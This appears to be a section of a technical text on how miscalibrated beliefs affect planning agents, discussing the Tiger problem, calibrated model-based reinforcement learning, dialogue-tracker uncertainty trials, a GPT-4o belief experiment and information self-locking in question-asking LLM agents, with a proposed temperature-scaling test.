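The guarantee applies to averages over a fixed population and to decision rules that use only the belief. Even the Tiger tracker that always outputs 0.5 satisfies it, because it correctly predicts that opening either door loses 45 on average.

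### Planning with a miscalibrated model

An agent that plans sets its own threshold by using its model of the environment to calculate how much evidence to collect, so errors in that model affect both its beliefs and its plan. The double-counting tracker's beliefs would be exact if growls were right 97% of the time, and the half-counting tracker's if they were right 70% of the time. The table shows which lead would look best under each assumption, and what the agent would earn when growls are actually right 85% of the time.

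| Assumed accuracy of a growl | Best lead under that assumption | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (correct) | 3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 97% (overconfident) | 2 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 70% (underconfident) | 4 | −2.5 | 4.2 |

The two errors reduce the agent's reward by about the same amount if it has to play. But if it can decline, the underconfident agent will turn down a game worth 5.2, because it expects every plan to lose. Testers wouldn't find this error by looking for wrong doors, because the agent never opens a door.

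Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning agents that learn a model of how actions change the world. After fitting the model in the usual training loop, they also fit a correction on separate data so that the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. In their simplest example, an action leads to a good state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad state worth −1. A model that predicts a 0.6 probability of the good state values the action at 0.2, when its true expected value is 0.6. A model that confidently predicts a probability of 0 may stop the agent from ever trying the action and collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

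Malik and colleagues prove that a policy's average value under a calibrated model equals its true value. But calibration holds only for the data on which it was measured, so the result may not apply to a policy that chooses actions differently. Suppose the good state is worth 1 and the bad state -1, action A reaches the good state 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the data contain both actions equally often. A model that predicts 50% for both is calibrated on these data and gives the right value for a policy that chooses at random. But it values "always choose A" at 0 instead of 0.8, and it gives no reason to prefer A.

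Malik and colleagues also argue that, among models with the same proper score, a calibrated one is much better than a sharper but miscalibrated one. We can check this in Tiger by comparing two agents. One uses the double-counting tracker, and the other uses the exact posterior but hears slightly less accurate growls, which are right 83% of the time. After one growl, both have a yes/no Brier score of 0.142. With a threshold of 0.95, the calibrated agent earns 2.7 and the double-counting agent earns −7.5. With a threshold of 0.99, the calibrated agent earns 4.6 and the double-counting agent earns 4.0.

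The result changes if the designer can choose a threshold for each tracker. With a threshold of 0.9995, the double-counting agent waits for a lead of three and earns 5.2, while the other agent earns at most 4.6 with any threshold. Adjusting the policy can compensate for overconfidence, but it can't recover information that the growls never carried. So calibration matters most when the policy is fixed or when many users with different policies rely on the same tracker.

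Malik and colleagues compared the same algorithm with and without the correction. In one set of experiments, an agent repeatedly chose among several options after seeing a description of the situation. The algorithm, LinUCB, picks the option with the highest plausible reward, calculated as the estimated reward plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Each version made 2,000 choices in each of ten trials.

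| Dataset | Reward without correction | Reward with correction | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (artificial) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (artificial) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

The correction made no difference on artificial data that fitted LinUCB's assumptions, as expected if the algorithm was already well calibrated there. On three of the four real datasets, the gains were far larger than the stated margins of error, but on the fourth, Mushroom, the margins overlapped. The paper also reports that a corrected planner for a simulated running robot matched the best results with half as much data as the previous leading method.

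This is fairly direct evidence that calibration can improve decisions. However, the predictions were about rewards and next states, not about a hidden state tracked over time. The two versions of LinUCB also made different choices and so learned from different data. The correction may have helped partly by changing how much the agent explored, and a designer could also change that by adjusting the multiple of the standard deviation.

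### The 2021 dialogue trials

In the 2021 study that introduced SetSUMBT, van Niekerk and colleagues tested how a dialogue tracker's uncertainty affects the rest of the system. They used reinforcement learning to train policies that choose the system's next action. To keep the input small, they gave each policy only the most likely value of every slot and a confidence in that value, not the full distribution. One version removed the uncertainty by rounding every confidence to 0 or 1. Other versions kept the confidences, and some added the total uncertainty or the knowledge uncertainty of each slot.

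The researchers trained the policies on a simulated user, which they made harder to understand by varying the wording of 20% of its actions, so that a request for one person might become "It will be just me." For each version, they trained five policies from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 simulated dialogues. They then chose one policy per version for a trial in which 380 people recruited online together held about 550 dialogues with each of six systems. A dialogue counted as a success if the person believed the system had met every requirement and supplied all the information.

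| Tracker | Policy's information about uncertainty | Success with simulator | Success with people | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetSUMBT | None (rounded) | 78.67% | 48.99% | 2.68 |
| SetSUMBT | Confidence | 83.25% | 67.05% | 3.47 |
| Distilled | None (rounded) | 82.25% | 64.09% | 3.29 |
| Distilled | Confidence | 83.75% | not tested | not tested |
| Distilled | Confidence and total | 86.83% | 68.25% | 3.36 |
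| Distribution-distilled | None (rounded) | 83.75% | 66.25% | 3.35 |
| Distribution-distilled | Confidence | 84.08% | not tested | not tested |
| Distribution-distilled | Confidence and total | 84.83% | not tested | not tested |
| Distribution-distilled | Confidence and knowledge | 85.17% | 71.61% | 3.52 |

Keeping the confidences helped in every comparison. An example from the human trial suggests why. A person asked for a hotel that was "eastern", and the system asked again which area they wanted. The person answered "the east", which the tracker could match to one of its values. A policy given only a rounded confidence would have had no sign that the first answer was doubtful.

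These results show that having uncertainty is useful, but they don't show how much calibrating it helps. Rounding turns 0.55 and 0.99 into the same number, so no policy can tell them apart from the rounded value. Sharpening with a temperature keeps them distinct, so a policy can learn to compensate. Agent-BRACE's lower success with only two verbal labels is limited as evidence about calibration for the same reason as the rounding results.

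A comparison between trackers gives more direct evidence. Both distilled trackers had about half of SetSUMBT's ECE, but when the policies received only confidences, success in simulation rose by less than one percentage point, from 83.25% with SetSUMBT to 83.75% and 84.08% with the distilled trackers. Calibration may matter little for this task. But the researchers trained each policy on its own tracker's beliefs, so a policy could learn to treat a confidence of 0.9 from SetSUMBT as a lower probability. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

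The 18-point gain with people is less certain than it looks. The rounded SetSUMBT system succeeded in 49% of dialogues, while the rounded versions of the two distilled trackers succeeded in 64% and 66%, although the trackers' joint goal accuracies differ by just over one point. Adding uncertainty to the distilled systems raised success by only 4 and 5 points. An unusually poor policy in the rounded SetSUMBT system would explain both facts. The researchers chose the policy closest to its group's average in simulation, but it may not have been typical with people, and they tested only one policy per condition, so this can't be checked.

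The paper reports that each of these gains is statistically significant. If all the dialogues were independent, the difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the 4-point gain would not be statistically significant on its own. Each participant tried both versions of a tracker, which allows a more sensitive paired test. But even a perfect paired test would account only for variation between dialogues, not between training runs.

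The human trial gives little support to the further claim that extra measures of uncertainty help beyond confidence. No distilled system in that trial received confidence alone, so the comparison has to be between two different trackers. SetSUMBT with confidence succeeded in 67% of dialogues, and the distilled tracker with total uncertainty succeeded in 68%, with a slightly lower rating. The evidence from simulation is stronger, since the same distilled tracker rose from 83.75% to 86.83% when the policy also received total uncertainty.

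A smaller experiment in the paper shows how much a policy depends on the kind of belief it learned from. Before reinforcement learning, the policies learned to imitate the actions in MultiWOZ, one from oracle states (the dataset's labels, with no uncertainty) and the other from the distilled tracker's own beliefs. When both were tested with that tracker, the policy trained on oracle states succeeded in 36.50% of simulated dialogues and the other in 46.08%. A policy that has seen only certain and correct states has had no chance to learn what to do when the tracker's confidence is 0.6 or when the tracker has made a mistake. The difference is much larger than the effect of halving ECE, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tracker's errors from that of its confidence.

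### GPT-4o and the exact posterior

In September 2026, Chattopadhayay and Halder tested whether a language model acts better when it receives the exact posterior from their external Bayes filter, the Belief-State Engine. GPT-4o played 40 episodes of Tiger in each of three setups. It received only the latest growl in the first, kept a belief in its own words in the second, and received the exact posterior as a list of probabilities in the third.

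| Version | Right door | Average listens | Average discounted reward, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest growl only | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) |
| Belief in words | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) |
| Exact posterior | 38 of 40 (95%) | 1.45 | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) |

All the agents heard one growl before their first choice. GPT-4o then opened a door immediately in every episode when it wasn't given the exact posterior, but usually listened again when it was. The paper describes the prompt as asking for the action with the highest expected immediate reward. At confidence p, opening has an expected reward of 110p − 100 and listening has a reward of −1, so opening is the better choice only when p is above 0.90. A correct reading of one growl gives a confidence of 0.85, which favors listening.

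Opening at once could equally result from an overconfident belief or from ignoring the payoffs, and the calibration scores can't distinguish the two. The evaluation counts any belief it can't parse as 50/50, and the version that kept its belief in words has exactly the average scores of a 50/50 belief, a Brier score of 0.500 and a log loss of 0.693. The software probably never extracted a usable probability from the model's text. The version with only the latest growl has a Brier score of 0.325, exactly the score of a fixed belief of 0.85 when 32 out of 40 growls are correct, so it appears to measure the filter rather than GPT-4o.

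The rewards are also uncertain. The paper states that only the exact-posterior version's interval excludes zero, but its table shows that all three intervals include it. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the exact-posterior version again for 25 episodes, it chose the right door in 21 of them (84%) and lost 9.23 on average. An agent that always waited for a lead of two would have less than a 1% chance of opening four or more wrong doors in 25 episodes. So GPT-4o probably sometimes opened a door too early, even with an exact belief.

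The other task had a much larger hidden state. The agent scanned six machines with an unreliable scanner and tried to break into the vulnerable ones. The version with a belief in words earned the most on average, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the exact posterior and −5.40 for the latest observation alone. All three intervals include zero and overlap heavily, so the result doesn't show that any version is better. Together, the two tasks give some evidence that an exact belief helps in a simple problem. They don't measure how much overconfidence harms decisions, because no version received a belief that was wrong by a known amount.

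### Agents that stop seeking information

If an agent learns its tracker and policy together, poor belief updates can also affect which actions it learns. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that must ask questions before answering and are rewarded only at the end. They found that the reward could rise during training without the agents' questions becoming more informative.

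Their explanation is that a good question earns credit only if the agent uses the answer. Suppose an agent asks a patient the right question but leaves its diagnosis unchanged. The final reward is then no higher than after a useless question, so training does not favour the good one. With fewer useful answers, the agent also gets less practice at updating its belief. The researchers call this trap information self-locking, and prove under several assumptions that an agent that starts out poor at both asking questions and updating its belief needs many training steps to escape.

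To test the explanation, they kept the question sequences fixed and replaced the agent's updates with updates from hand-written rules or a stronger model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated more strongly with reward. This is good evidence that poor updating had been hiding the questions' value, because the questions and answers were the same in both cases.

In MediQ, a simulated medical consultation, replacing every patient answer with "Unknown" lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training and from 61.00 to 55.50 after training. The trained agent performed better but depended less on what the patient said. A measure of how consistently it kept its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

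An agent that keeps its first judgement isn't necessarily overconfident, since that judgement may be a good one. Zou and colleagues measured how beliefs changed, not whether stated probabilities matched outcomes. Still, overconfidence could contribute to the same trap. In the planning table above, the agent that overrated its growls stopped one short of the best lead. An agent that is nearly certain after one answer will calculate that it has little to gain from asking another question.

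The proposed remedy, AREW, marks each question and each belief update as helpful or unhelpful and shifts credit towards the helpful ones. It beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. On MediQ, with a small Qwen model, the score rose from 50.50 to 61.25, and on the harder version of a troubleshooting task it rose from 21.33 to 42.33.

AREW can improve scores without improving calibration, because it marks an update as helpful whenever the probability of the true answer goes up. In Tiger, 15% of growls are misleading, and a correct update after one of these lowers the probability of the truth, so AREW would mark it as unhelpful. When the evidence is accurate, AREW would mark an update that is too large as helpful, just as it would one of the right size. Anyone who uses this method should therefore measure calibration separately after training.

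Rewards that depend on the belief itself can create the opposite incentive. In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) trained agents to visit as many different states as possible when they couldn't observe their true state. If the reward measures the variety of states drawn from the agent's belief, the agent can score well by staying uncertain about where it is. They call this the hallucination problem and counter it with a penalty on uncertain beliefs. Their agents influence the belief only through their actions. If training could also change the tracker, it could avoid the penalty by making the tracker overconfident.

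### A test that isolates calibration

To measure how much miscalibration harms decisions, a tester has to change the confidence and nothing else. Temperature scaling suits this because it keeps the answers in the same order and, unless the numbers are rounded, loses no information.

1. Start with a calibrated belief. In a simulator this can be the exact posterior, and elsewhere it can be a tracker with a temperature fitted on separate data.
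2. Train or choose a policy that works well with this belief, then freeze it.
3. Apply a temperature between the tracker and the policy, for example 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Apply it only to the copy that the policy receives, so that it doesn't accumulate in later updates.
4. Run every temperature on the same starting states and random seeds. Record the reward, the wrong actions, the length of each episode and the episodes that end without a decision.
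5. Measure the signed gap again in every condition, because different actions lead to different histories.
6. Repeat the whole test with several independently trained policies.

The exact results for Tiger show what to expect with two fixed thresholds.

| Temperature | Reward at threshold 0.95 | Reward at threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
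| 1.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the temperature with the highest reward in the table is 1.5, although the belief is exact at 1. A tester who chose the temperature by reward would make a perfect tracker underconfident to compensate for a bad threshold. This is why the second step matters. If reward peaks at a temperature other than 1, the tester should check the policy first.

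The tester can then retrain the policy at each temperature and compare its reward with the frozen policy's. If retraining recovers the lost reward, the loss came from a mismatch between policy and tracker. In the 2021 dialogue study, this comparison would show whether training each policy on its own tracker hid the benefit of a lower ECE. Adding a condition with rounded confidences would show how much worse the policy does with no confidence information at all.

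The dialogue version needs little new setup, since the policies already take confidences as input and the simulator can run thousands of conversations. It needs a separate temperature for each group of similarly sized slots, because a single temperature would flatten the distributions for the largest slots most. The Belief-State Engine is also suitable, because its posterior passes through a separate program before it reaches the language model.

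The test needs far more than 40 episodes. Opening a wrong door is rare but earns 110 less than opening a right one, so the reward varies a lot between episodes. A tester would need roughly 2,700 independent episodes at each lead to measure the difference of 1.2 between leads of two and three with a standard error of 0.4. Using the same seeds across conditions should reduce that number, and counting wrong doors and listens separately would show where any difference came from.
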